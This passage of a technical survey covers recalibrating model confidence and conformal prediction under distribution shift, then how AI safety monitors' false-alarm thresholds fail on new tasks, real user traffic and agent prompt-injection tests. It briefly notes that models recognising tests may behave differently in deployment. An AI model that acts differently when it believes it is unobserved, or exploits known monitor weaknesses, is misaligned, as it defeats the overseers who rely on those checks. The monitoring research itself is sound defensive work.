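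A temperature fitted to an earlier version of a model could leave the new version overconfident if confidence has risen faster than accuracy. If accuracy has caught up with confidence, the same temperature could make the model underconfident, because it still corrects for overconfidence that training has already reduced.

Developers can try to prevent the problem by rewarding calibration during training. Ma, Wen and colleagues found that two existing such methods reduced calibration error but lowered accuracy. Their own method has the model state its confidence after its answer and rewards the two separately. Across five maths tests, it lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.435 to 0.128 and matched the accuracy of ordinary GRPO.

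### A calibrator that learns alongside the model

Ni and colleagues left the model's training unchanged and trained a second, much smaller network beside it. They call the method CoCal, for companion confidence calibration. It works as follows:

1. While the main model trains, save the internal activations for each response it writes, together with the program's verdict on the answer.
2. Summarise each response by its last token's activations and the average over all its tokens.
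3. Train a four-layer network to predict from this summary whether the answer was correct, going through the responses in the order in which the model wrote them.
4. In use, run the small network on each new response and report its output as the confidence.

Reinforcement learning already produces the labels, so no extra labeling is needed. The responses also include many errors from early in training, which become rarer as the model improves. Ni and colleagues also trained the same kind of network only on the finished model's responses, with the same number per question, and its confidence estimates were worse.

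Expected calibration error (ECE) was around 0.10 after 40 training steps. After 120 steps, it averaged 0.096 across five maths tests, with an AUROC of 0.896. Two methods that trained the main model to report its own confidence had higher ECE (0.105 and 0.139) and lower accuracy (by 9.9 and 5.0 points). Ni and colleagues also report that a trained companion still works when the main model shifts, and that its advantage grows on factual questions unlike those in its training.

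This is the best evidence that one calibrator can survive changes in capability, but it does not show that a fitted temperature would. The companion was trained on many stages of the model's training, and it takes the model's activations as input, so it can give different probabilities to two answers with the same stated confidence. It also requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models rarely give customers.

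### New inference settings

A correction can fail even when nobody has replaced or retrained the model. Operators often quantize a model, storing its numbers with fewer bits to save memory, and they may change its temperature. Doula and Mühlhäuser measured how such changes affect conformal prediction sets. They tested eight small language models on questions with a fixed list of answers, using every combination of three precisions (16, 8 and 4 bits) and four temperatures (0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2). Temperature here rescales the logits behind the candidate answers' probabilities, as in temperature scaling.

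In the main test, the models ran at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5, with a coverage target of 90%. The table gives the average coverage over the eight models when calibration used this setting and when it used each of the other eleven settings.

| Dataset | Same setting | Other settings, mean | Other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic questions) | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
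| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| DBpedia-14 (topic classification) | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |

On a fourth dataset, which tests whether a model picks the right action on a phone, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target.

A temperature mismatch can lower coverage because it changes the probability of the correct answer but not the threshold. Suppose there are two options and the correct one's logit is 1.5 lower. At a temperature of 2, the correct option has a probability of 0.32, so a threshold of 0.20 calibrated at that temperature includes it in the prediction set. At a temperature of 0.5, its probability is 0.05, so the same threshold excludes it. The opposite mismatch makes the sets too large. A threshold of 0.04 calibrated at the lower temperature would include almost every option at the higher one.

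The main test shows the effect at its most damaging because it used the lowest of the four temperatures. Nine of the eleven other settings had a higher one, so nearly every mismatch pushed coverage down. When Doula and Mühlhäuser kept 4-bit precision but averaged over all four running temperatures, mean coverage on MMLU-Pro with mismatched calibration was 0.842 instead of 0.639. This average understates the problem, because sets that are too large at high temperatures offset some of the misses at low ones. The worst mismatches still averaged 0.719.

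Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that a change in either precision or temperature is enough to cause the problem, but their evidence is much stronger for temperature. To study precision, they fixed the running temperature at 0.5 and averaged over the three levels of precision. The calibration settings still included all four temperatures, so only two of the eleven mismatches in each average differed in precision alone.

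The size of the effect also varied widely between models. On DBpedia-14, coverage under mismatch, averaged over running temperatures, ranged from 0.567 for one model to 0.922 for another. The researchers found no ordering of the settings that predicted how serious a mismatch would be.

A developer who knows the new setting can usually avoid the problem without new labels. After a temperature change, the developer only has to rescale the stored logits of the calibration cases and recompute the threshold. After a precision change, they have to run the model on those cases again, but the correct answers stay the same. The existing labels can be reused only because the answers come from a fixed list. If the model writes free text, a new setting can change its answers, and someone has to grade them again.

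If the setting can vary without the developer's knowledge, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating separately under every plausible setting and using the most cautious threshold. In the main test, this restored 90% coverage for nearly every model and dataset but made the prediction sets larger.

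## Can a failing correction be detected or repaired without many new labels?

Refitting a correction takes labelled cases from the target setting, which can be slow and expensive to collect. Unlabelled cases are usually plentiful, because any system in use produces them. Methods that rely on unlabelled cases need an assumption about how the target differs from the source, and they can do harm when that assumption is wrong.

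### Why unlabelled cases are not enough

Afrin and Shihab prove this with an example of two possible worlds. Suppose a language model judge, which grades answers, moves to a new domain where all the cases look alike and get the same score. In one world 1/4 of the answers are correct, and in the other 3/4 are. The labelled source cases and the unlabelled target cases are identical in both worlds, so any procedure that uses only these data must output the same probability q in both.

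The errors are |q − 1/4| in one world and |q − 3/4| in the other. They add up to at least 1/2, so at least one is 1/4 or more. The safest choice, q = 1/2, is off by 1/4 in both worlds. More unlabelled cases don't help, because they would look the same in either world.

The proof allows any relationship between the target labels and the inputs and scores. A method that works without target labels has to rule out some of these relationships in advance.

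### Testing corrections on thirteen judges

Afrin and Shihab tested several such methods on judges that read a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, then gave a probability that the model's answer was correct. They used 40 questions from each of eight domains, including maths problems, code, summaries and yes-or-no questions. For each judge, they fitted corrections on 24 questions from one domain and tested them on 24 from another, for all 56 ordered pairs of domains. They kept the other 16 questions in each target domain as a small labelled sample.

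Eight small judges graded answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B (448 transfers) and then answers from Llama-3.2-1B (another 448). Four judges with 7–9 billion parameters added 224 transfers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 added 56, for a total of 1,176.

The harm rate is the share of transfers in which correction worsened the Brier score. The table covers the eight small judges. Its Brier scores are for the Qwen answers, where the uncorrected average was 0.414.

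| Correction | Data from the target | Mean Brier score | Harm rate, Qwen answers | Harm rate, Llama answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling, fitted on source | none | 0.362 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Temperature, fitted on source | none | 0.267 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Temperature, fitted on the seven other domains | none | 0.251 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Platt scaling with importance weights | unlabelled | 0.362 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
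| Platt scaling with estimated base rate | unlabelled | 0.437 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Platt scaling, fitted on target | 16 labels | 0.278 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Temperature, fitted on target | 16 labels | 0.243 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Source-fitted Platt scaling did harm more often than source-fitted temperature scaling, probably because its constant term fits the source's base rate. In a fifth of the source fits, the Platt slope fell below 0.01, so the correction gave every answer almost the same probability. If 10% of the source answers were correct, that probability would be about 0.10, even in a domain where 80% were correct. Temperature scaling has no constant term and mostly pulled these overconfident scores towards 0.5.

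The harm rate is a lenient test here because the original scores were so poor. Giving every answer a probability of 0.5 produces a Brier score of 0.25. Of the corrections in the table, only the target-fitted temperature does better, and only by 0.007.

Corrections fitted on source data did worse with better judges. The 7–9B judges had an average uncorrected Brier score of 0.299. Platt scaling fitted on source data raised the average by 0.018 and worsened the score in 55% of transfers, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 target labels lowered the average by 0.118. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an uncorrected score of 0.232, which the source-fitted version raised by 0.052 and the target-fitted version lowered by 0.052.

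These results are less certain than they would be with 448 independent transfers. A correction fitted on the target doesn't depend on the source, so the 448 transfers contain only 64 distinct results for it, one per judge and domain, and its harm rate of 0.09 means it did harm in 6 of them. The 95% interval for that rate is 0 to 0.24, and the interval for the source-fitted temperature's harm rate is 0.02 to 0.26, so the difference between them could be due to chance. The domains were small, both models that wrote the answers were weak, and only one judge was a frontier model. In two domains, the correctness labels came from word overlap with a reference text, with a small model deciding borderline cases.

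### Accuracy gaps as a warning sign

Afrin and Shihab show that a correction can work in one target and fail in another even when both differ from the source by the same amount in accuracy. The accuracy gap alone is therefore not a reliable sign of failure. Suppose a judge gives half of the answers a score of 1/4 and the other half 3/4. In the source, these scores match the share of correct answers, so overall accuracy is 1/2. The same is true in one target. In another, 3/4 of the low-scored answers are correct and only 1/4 of the high-scored ones. Accuracy is 1/2 in both targets, so neither has an accuracy gap, but the calibration error is 0 in the first and 1/2 in the second.

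A large gap in accuracy can also be harmless if the scores change with accuracy. Calibration error is at least the difference between accuracy and the mean corrected score, so a gap implies calibration error only to the extent that the mean score doesn't change to match it.

In the experiments, the correlation between the accuracy gap and the change in Brier score from source-fitted Platt scaling was 0.25 on the Qwen answers, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and only 0.09 on the Llama answers. The uncorrected judge's Brier score on the 16 labelled target questions more consistently predicted how well the corrected scores would do. Both measures need target labels, which the developer could instead use to refit the correction.

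### Importance weighting

Importance weighting assumes covariate shift, and makes the source data resemble the target by counting some source cases more than others. The weight of an input x is:

w(x) = P_target(x) / P_source(x)

In the earlier example of a model that is right on 90% of arithmetic questions and 60% of geometry questions, the share of arithmetic falls from 2/3 to 1/3. Arithmetic questions therefore get a weight of 1/2 and geometry questions a weight of 2. The weighted source accuracy is 2/3 × 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 2 × 0.6 = 0.7, which equals the target accuracy. A correction fitted to the weighted cases would lower the model's confidence from 0.8 to 0.7.

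The same reasoning works for any loss L, such as the log loss of a corrected score:

E_target[L] = Σₓ P_target(x) Σ_y P(y | x) L(x, y)

= Σₓ P_source(x) w(x) Σ_y P(y | x) L(x, y) = E_source[w(X) L]

The second line replaces P_target(x) with P_source(x) w(x) and assumes that P(y | x) is the same in both settings. The temperature that minimizes the weighted source loss therefore also minimizes the target loss. The identity also requires that every input in the target could have occurred in the source, because no weight can make up for missing inputs.

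Developers rarely know the weights, so they estimate them with a classifier trained to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and assigns an input a 2/3 probability of coming from the target, that input gets a weight of (2/3) / (1/3) = 2.

In Afrin and Shihab's tests, weighting had almost no effect. The classifier used the words and word pairs in each question, and it could separate the two domains perfectly (median AUROC 1.0) because a maths problem and a programming task have little text in common. Every source question looked about equally unlike the target, so all of them got nearly the same weight. Once the weights were rescaled to average 1, the weighted fit was almost the same as the unweighted one.

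The effective sample size, a common diagnostic, would not have revealed this failure. It is calculated as (Σw)² / Σw² and estimates how many equally weighted cases would carry as much information as the weighted ones. Its median here was 23.9 out of 24, which was high only because the weights barely varied. The classifier's AUROC is a more useful warning.

The researchers also ran artificial tests in which source and target did overlap. In one of these, weighting lowered the average Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, about as much as the true weights did (0.257). The code therefore worked, and the lack of overlap likely explains the failure on real domains. A different representation of the questions might show more overlap.

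Weighting can also make calibration worse. Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, applied two importance-weighted versions of temperature scaling to an ImageNet classifier. On black-and-white sketches of the same objects, the ECE was 22.3% without correction and 16.1% with ordinary temperature scaling, but 38.8% and 52.2% with the weighted versions. They attribute similar failures on artificially corrupted images to poor weight estimates, caused by the large difference between clean and corrupted images. Poor weight estimates may also explain the sketch results.

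### Estimating the new base rate

If only the base rate has changed, adding a known constant to the log-odds corrects the scores exactly, as explained earlier. The target's base rate is usually unknown, but developers can estimate it from unlabelled scores with a procedure that Saerens and colleagues published in 2002:

1. Start with the source's base rate.
2. Adjust every target score for the current base rate.
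3. Take the average of the adjusted scores as the new base rate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the base rate stops changing.

Suppose half of the source answers are correct, and a judge gives a high score to 80% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones. An answer with a high score then has an 80% chance of being correct, and one with a low score has a 20% chance. In the target, 75% of answers get high scores, so the first estimate of the share that are correct is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. Adjusting the chances for a base rate of 0.65 and averaging again gives 0.74, and repeating these steps brings the estimate to 0.917. If the judge still gives high scores to 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, this is the only base rate at which 75% of answers would get high scores.

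The judge may instead have become more lenient. If only half the answers are correct, and the judge gives high scores to 90% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones, 75% of answers still get high scores. The true chances of being correct are 60% for a high score and 20% for a low one. The procedure changes the probabilities from 0.80 and 0.20 to 0.98 and 0.73, so both are much further from the true chances than before.

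In Afrin and Shihab's tests, estimating the base rate was the only correction that worsened the average Brier score. It did harm in 49% of transfers on the Qwen answers and 59% on the Llama answers. It helped in an artificial test where only the base rate changed, lowering the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214, though using the true base rate lowered it to 0.173. It probably did worse in the other tests because judges' responses to correct and wrong answers also vary by domain.

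### Matching the shift to an artificial one

Salvador and colleagues proposed a method that uses only the model's confidence on the new inputs. It works as follows:

1. Pixelate the labelled calibration images at five levels of severity, and keep the clean set as well.
2. Fit a temperature to each of the six sets.
3. Calculate the model's mean confidence on the unlabelled target images.
4. Use the temperature from the set with the closest mean confidence.

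On the sketches, this lowered the ECE to 10.7%. A random sample of 100 target images was enough to estimate the mean confidence. On Office-Home, a set of photographs and drawings of everyday objects, it did not help. The average ECE over 12 shifts was 14.3%, compared with 13.9% with ordinary temperature scaling and 14.0% with no correction.

The method assumes that a given fall in confidence always means the same fall in accuracy, but Su and colleagues found that corruptions lowered confidence much more than equally hard new kinds of animals and objects did. Matching on confidence would therefore underestimate the shift to the new kinds and set the temperature too low.

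### Certifying failure with labels

A developer with some target labels might want proof that a correction has failed before replacing it. Afrin and Shihab's certificate gives a lower bound on the correction's calibration error in the target, which holds with 95% probability:

lower bound = accuracy gap − change in mean corrected score − source error − 4ε_source − 2ε_target

Source error is the difference between accuracy and mean corrected score in the source. All three differences are absolute values. The ε terms allow for sampling error:

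ε = √(ln(4(K + 1) / 0.05) / 2n)

Here n is the number of labelled cases and K is the number of corrections under test. If the lower bound is above the developer's tolerance, the correction has failed. If it is below, the result is inconclusive.

With six corrections and 16 labels in each domain, ε is 0.44 and the total allowance is about 2.7. An accuracy gap can't be larger than 1, so the certificate can't detect any failure with so few labels. With 1,024 labels in each domain, the allowance is still 0.33, so the other terms must add up to more than 0.43 to prove an error above 0.10. In simulations based on the real judges, the certificate detected 13% of such failures with 1,024 labels and none with 128.

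The developer can run a stronger test with the same labels by comparing accuracy with the mean corrected score directly in the target, which removes the source terms. The difference between them is never smaller than the accuracy gap minus the other two differences, and its allowance is only 2ε_target, or 0.11 with 1,024 labels. The certificate's low power is therefore partly due to its indirect design. But even the direct test has an allowance of 0.89 with 16 labels.

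### How many labels does refitting need?

Afrin and Shihab got the best average result by fitting a temperature to sixteen labels, though sixteen were far too few to prove that the old correction had failed. Refitting can help without that proof because it only has to give a better estimate than the old correction, and these scores were so overconfident that even a rough temperature improved them.

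Sixteen labels may not be enough for a more accurate judge. A judge whose score is on the correct side of 0.5 for 95% of answers has a 44% chance of making no errors on 16 cases. The fitted temperature would then fall towards zero, as explained earlier. Other studies described above used 50 labels for one model's maths answers and 100 for each new model that a separate judge assessed. The standard error of an accuracy estimate is at most 12.5 percentage points with 16 labels, about 7 with 50 and 5 with 100, so 50 to 100 labels seems a safer minimum for one temperature in one domain. Rare errors or separate corrections for several groups would require more.

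### Weighted conformal prediction

Importance weights can also repair conformal prediction under covariate shift. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) introduced a version that counts each calibration error in proportion to its weight. As a precaution, the method treats the new case's error as infinite and weights it too. The corrected interval uses the smallest error at which the cumulative share of the weight reaches the target coverage.

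Suppose the six smallest of the earlier calibration errors (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 15) come from easy questions and the other three from hard ones, and the share of easy questions later falls from 2/3 to 1/3. Dividing each type's new share by its old share gives easy questions a weight of 1/2 and hard ones a weight of 2. For a new hard question, the total weight, including its own, is 6 × 1/2 + 3 × 2 + 2 = 11. Errors up to 9 account for 7/11 of this, or 64%, and errors up to 15 account for 82%. An interval with 80% coverage therefore has to extend 15 points on each side of the estimate, instead of 9 without weights. For 90% coverage, the interval becomes infinite, because all nine errors together account for only 82% of the weight.

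With the correct weights, the method guarantees at least the target coverage on average over calibration sets and new cases. Like ordinary conformal prediction, it doesn't guarantee this coverage for every kind of input. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a 2024 textbook, extends the approach to label shift by basing the weights on how common each label is in the two settings.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, each with five input variables. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 90.2% of cases without a shift and 82.2% after they changed the mix of inputs. The true weights restored coverage to 90.8%, and weights estimated with a classifier gave 91.0%.

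Coverage varied more between repetitions when weights were used, because weighting reduces the effective sample size. In the example above, the nine calibration cases are equivalent to only (6 × 1/2 + 3 × 2)² / (6 × 1/4 + 3 × 4) = 6 equally weighted ones. Guaranteeing coverage for one particular calibration set can require many more calibration cases. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the weight is about 21 in one region and 0.99 everywhere else. That region must be very rare in the source, but a bound based on the largest weight is as loose as if the whole calibration set were 21 times smaller.

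### Weighting for language models

Text makes the weights harder to estimate. A new prompt may look so unlike the calibration prompts that its own weight exceeds all of theirs combined. That weight goes to the infinite error, so the method returns every possible answer. Lin, Li and colleagues made two changes to avoid this in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2026). They convert each prompt into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, and train the classifier on those. They also replace the new prompt's weight with the largest weight of any calibration prompt.

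Lin and colleagues tested 16 open models on multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another, with a coverage target of 90%. With ordinary conformal prediction, several models missed the target on more than half of the 272 subject pairs. The new method raised median coverage for all 16 models but made the answer sets somewhat larger. Coverage rose most on the pairs where it had been lowest. They take this as evidence that the method adapts to the shift, although those pairs also had the most room for improvement.

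The guarantee is weaker than the original weighted method's. Coverage is at least 90% minus a term that depends on how much the models' errors differ between the two subjects, and developers can't calculate that term without target labels.

With the setting Lin and colleagues recommend, the method does not become more cautious when all the calibration prompts have low weights, although they also argue that it does. The setting makes the new prompt's weight equal to the largest calibration weight, so multiplying all the calibration weights by the same factor changes nothing. If every calibration prompt is equally unlike the target, as in Afrin and Shihab's tests, the method reduces to ordinary conformal prediction and gives no extra protection.

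### Adaptive conformal inference

In some uses, the correct answer becomes known soon after each prediction. A forecast of tomorrow's share price, for example, gets its label a day later. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use these labels to adjust the intervals continually. If α is the acceptable miss rate, the method calibrates each interval to a working miss rate α_t, which it updates after every case:

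α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − miss_t)

Here miss_t is 1 if the interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the working rate stays level only when coverage is 90%.

The method guarantees long-run coverage without any assumptions about the data. If the working rate falls below 0, the interval includes every value, so the next case is a hit and the rate rises again. If it rises above 1, the interval is empty and the next case is a miss. The rate therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, which limits how far hits and misses can get out of balance. After T cases, the share of misses differs from α by at most:

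(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

With a starting rate of 0.1 and the same step size, the bound is 181/T, or 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 1.8 after 10,000. The guarantee is weak for short sequences, although actual performance is often much better.

Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on daily stock volatility with a coverage target of 90%. During the 2008 financial crisis, intervals with a fixed α failed to cover the volatility of Fannie Mae, an American mortgage company, while the adaptive method's coverage stayed close to the target. They also predicted votes in the 2020 presidential election for about 3,000 American counties, going through the counties in order of time zone. The fixed method's coverage fell sharply when the time zone changed, but the adaptive method's coverage stayed near 90%.

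Adaptive conformal inference needs a label after every prediction, and Gibbs and Candès leave delayed labels as an open problem. If experts must check each answer by hand, the method can require far more labels than refitting a temperature. It also reacts only after misses occur. If a shift raises the miss rate from 10% to 30%, the working rate falls by an average of only 0.001 per case at first, so lowering it from 0.10 to 0.02 would take at least 80 cases.

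### What long-run coverage can hide

In *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) point out that a method can have perfect long-run coverage and still be useless. To reach a 90% target, it could include every possible answer in 90% of cases and no answers in the other 10%, but its sets would contain no information.

Adaptive conformal inference behaves almost like this if the step size is very large. With γ = 10, each hit raises the working rate by 1 and each miss lowers it by 9. From a starting rate of 0.1, the method soon repeats a cycle of ten cases, in which eight or nine of the sets include everything and there is exactly one miss. Coverage is 90% however bad the model is. The bound on long-run coverage is also tighter than before, at 1.09/T instead of 181/T, so a tighter bound doesn't mean the sets are more useful.

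Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that, even with stable data, strictly limiting long-run coverage error makes coverage at any given moment less accurate. Over a million independent cases, an ideal method with exactly a 90% chance of covering each one would average 100,000 misses, with a standard deviation of 300. Adaptive conformal inference with a step size of 0.005 can never be more than 181 misses away from the target. To stay within that limit, it has to keep making its intervals wider or narrower than they should be, so its coverage fluctuates around 90%.

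Gui and colleagues show that this drawback appears when the permitted deviation in coverage shrinks faster than 1/√T, the rate at which chance variation shrinks. For looser limits, their method uses ordinary split conformal prediction and overrides it only when the count of misses is about to break the limit. On stable data, the method's errors grow no faster than those of split conformal prediction.

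Long-run coverage can also hide differences between groups, as average coverage does in ordinary conformal prediction. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) treats coverage within each group as a separate requirement that Gibbs and Candès's guarantee does not include.

Bastani and colleagues' own method addresses both problems. It tracks coverage separately for each group the developer names, including overlapping ones, and for each threshold it uses to decide which answers to include in a set. A method that alternates between full and empty sets would fail this test, because its full sets have 100% coverage and its empty sets have 0%. The guarantee makes no assumptions about the data, but the permitted error for each combination of group and threshold shrinks only as about 1/√n, where n is the number of times that combination has occurred. Rare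 groups therefore need a long history of labelled cases before the guarantee is useful.

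## Do safety monitors keep their calibrated alarm rates in use?

A safety monitor scores an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions for possible harm. A high score can trigger an automated safeguard or send the case to a human reviewer (UK AI Security Institute, *Technical primer*, 2026). Developers set the alarm threshold by testing the monitor on harmless examples. Several studies from 2026 found that monitors raised far more false alarms in new conditions than the developers' targets allowed, in some cases more than ten times as many.

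### From a score to an alarm

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Decide what share of harmless cases the monitor may flag, such as 1%. This is the false-alarm budget.
2. Score a set of harmless examples.
3. Choose a threshold that about 1% of these scores exceed.
4. Freeze the threshold and raise an alarm for every later case that scores above it.

This closely resembles split conformal prediction, and it relies on the same assumption, that the calibration cases and later harmless cases are exchangeable.

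Budgets have to be small because harmful cases are usually rare. Let π be the share of cases that are harmful, d the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, and f the share of harmless cases that it flags. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely an alarm is to be real:

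chance that an alarm is real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose one message in 1,000 is harmful and a monitor flags 80% of harmful messages. If the monitor also flags 0.1% of harmless messages, 44% of its alarms are real. If that false-alarm rate rises to 1%, only 7% of alarms are real, and at 15%, about one in 190 is.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, distinguishes three ways in which a threshold can fail:

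- The developer has too few harmless examples to set it reliably.
- Few harmful cases score above it, even if they usually score higher than harmless ones.
- Harmless cases score differently in use than they did in calibration, so the wrong share of them exceeds it.

Collecting more examples from the same source solves only the shortage of data.

### How many harmless examples are enough?

Suppose a developer has a false-alarm budget of 0.1% and sets the threshold at the highest score among m harmless examples. Let c be the score that exactly 0.1% of all harmless cases exceed. The threshold is too low only if all m examples score below c, and the probability of that is 0.999^m. Keeping this probability at or below 5% requires:

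m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2

The developer therefore needs 2,995 examples. The same calculation applies to an existing threshold. If it produces no alarms on 2,995 independent harmless cases, the developer can be 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate is below 0.1%.

| False-alarm budget | Harmless examples needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

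With more than the minimum number of harmless examples, the developer can lower the threshold below the highest score and catch more harmful cases. Gao calculates how far the threshold can safely be lowered. With 100 harmless examples and a 10% budget, it can be the fifth-highest score, so only four examples exceed it. If ten of the 100 exceeded the threshold, there would be a 58% chance that the true rate was above 10%, even though the rate in the sample would match the budget.

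The examples must also be independent, which is a problem for agents that take many actions in one task. If a monitor has a 5% chance of flagging each harmless action and its errors are independent, it raises at least one false alarm in 40% of ten-action tasks. Without independence, the figure can be anywhere from 5% to 50%.

If reviewers handle whole tasks, the false-alarm budget should apply to whole tasks too. The developer can set the threshold using the highest score from each harmless task. A 5% budget then requires 59 independent tasks, however strongly the actions within a task depend on each other. Those tasks count as 59 cases even if each contains ten actions.

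### Activation monitors for agents

Gao applied these rules to activation monitors, small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. They take little compute to run and can raise an alarm before the model acts. In four tests, the monitors predicted whether a request was high-stakes, whether a model would refuse a request, whether an agent would follow an instruction planted in data it had read, and whether an agent would fail at a task in a web browser. An alarm counts as a detection if the case has the predicted property or event, and as a false alarm otherwise.

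| Prediction | Negative calibration cases | False alarms, 5% budget | Detections, 5% budget | False alarms, 10% budget | Detections, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes request | 69 | 1.0% | 50.0% | 2.0% | 64.6% |
| Refusal | 372 | 1.8% | 71.9% | 8.7% | 77.8% |
| Planted instruction | 100 | 0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
| Failed web task | 23 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

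In the planted-instruction test, on the AgentDojo benchmark, scores changed between calibration and use. The calibration data had given 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate was below 8.9%, but the monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 75 test cases, or 18.67%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%. The exact rate in use is less certain, with a 95% interval from 11% to 29%.

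The result also depends on how Gao defined a case. The agent attempted each task ten times, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the whole case. Two other monitors, one based on text and one combining text with activations, each had a false-alarm rate of 20% under this definition. When Gao reset their thresholds and counted only the first five attempts, the rates were 12% and 11%. A monitor for an agent that attempts each task once would need its own calibration.

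The same test shows poor separation. At the 5% budget, the main monitor raised no false alarms but detected only 2 of 38 cases. A version that averaged the activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual attempts but detected none of them.

A monitor can have a high AUROC and still detect no harmful cases at a strict threshold, because AUROC compares harmful cases with all harmless ones, while the threshold depends only on the highest-scoring few percent of harmless cases. For example, if every harmful case scores above 92% of harmless cases and below the other 8%, the AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that 5% of harmless cases exceed would catch no harmful cases.

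Training a monitor specifically for low false-alarm rates may help. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained one for rates up to 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit the detection rate rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A similar attempt for a 5% limit lowered the detection rate from 71.9% to 57.4%, so the approach is not reliable.

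### New kinds of harmless task

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tested a monitor called DonkeyRail, which flags an agent's reply if it closely resembles the stored emails the agent has read. Heavy copying can mean that a malicious instruction is spreading from one agent to another, but it also happens when people ask an agent to quote an email or reuse a template.

Xiao collected 192 harmless replies from each of two models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, and set the safety monitor's threshold separately for each model to allow at most three alarms. The monitor raised no alarms on those replies, but on 192 new harmless replies per model, it flagged 15 of Luna's (7.8%) and 69 of Sol's (35.9%).

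The replies were not independent, because each set came from 24 request templates used eight times each. Luna's 15 alarms could have come from as few as two templates, which could easily be due to chance. Sol's 69 alarms must have come from at least nine. Chance is an unlikely explanation for that many, because no calibration template produced an alarm. Xiao changed both the request templates and the format of the source emails, so the study can't show which change mattered. In an earlier test that used the same templates for calibration and testing, the monitor raised no false alarms.

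The mix of tasks has a large effect too. At its default threshold, the monitor flagged 71% of Luna's replies to requests for quotation or template reuse, but only 2% of its other replies. These copying tasks made up half of the test, so the overall rate was 36%. If they made up 5% of an office's email and the rate for each kind of task stayed the same, the overall rate would be about 5.5%. A false-alarm rate is therefore of little use for predicting what will happen elsewhere without a description of the harmless cases used to measure it.

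Xiao also found errors in the monitor's published false-alarm rates. The original software estimated the rate at a given threshold by interpolating between nearby points, instead of counting the cases above the threshold. Counting them changed the rate for 19 of 21 versions of the monitor, in one case from 50.0% to 1.5%.

### Real user traffic

Developers often calibrate monitors on curated prompts, which may differ from what users write. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this difference on five detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. Four of the detectors read a model's internal signals, and the fifth measures how unusual the text is. The study tested each detector with four open chat models, for 20 combinations.

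The detectors' thresholds were set for a 5% false-alarm rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of curated instructions. The detectors were then tested on harmless prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat, which contain real users' messages. On ToxicChat, a detector called MTK had false-alarm rates of 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the chat model. The highest rate for any detector was 30.4%. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and chat model exceeded 5%.

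Chance doesn't explain most of this. With only 200 calibration prompts, the false-alarm rate could reach about 9% even on similar data, but most combinations exceeded that. When Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK on equally small samples from ToxicChat instead of Dolly, its false-alarm rate was lower, so the source of the prompts mattered more than their number.

One cause was that Dolly prompts had lower scores than real users' prompts. For MTK and one other detector, the reference data that defined "harmless" also included Dolly prompts. The researchers removed exact overlaps, but these detectors were still calibrated on text similar to their reference data. Similarly, Balamurugan and Bush's intervals were too narrow because their calibration runs came from workloads that the system had already seen.

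Recalibrating on about 1,000 harmless ToxicChat prompts brought MTK's false-alarm rate to between 3.2% and 5.4% on other ToxicChat prompts. With a 1% budget, the rate was between 0.6% and 2.0%, but this range is imprecise because it represents only 3 to 10 false alarms on 500 test prompts. Thresholds also transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, although not perfectly. Recalibration raises the threshold, so the monitor also catches fewer harmful prompts.

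Recalibrating monitors of AI agents on realistic tests may not be enough. Models that identify a situation as a likely test may behave differently in deployment, so test data may not be exchangeable with deployment data. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) is relevant to this problem.

### Updates to the monitored model

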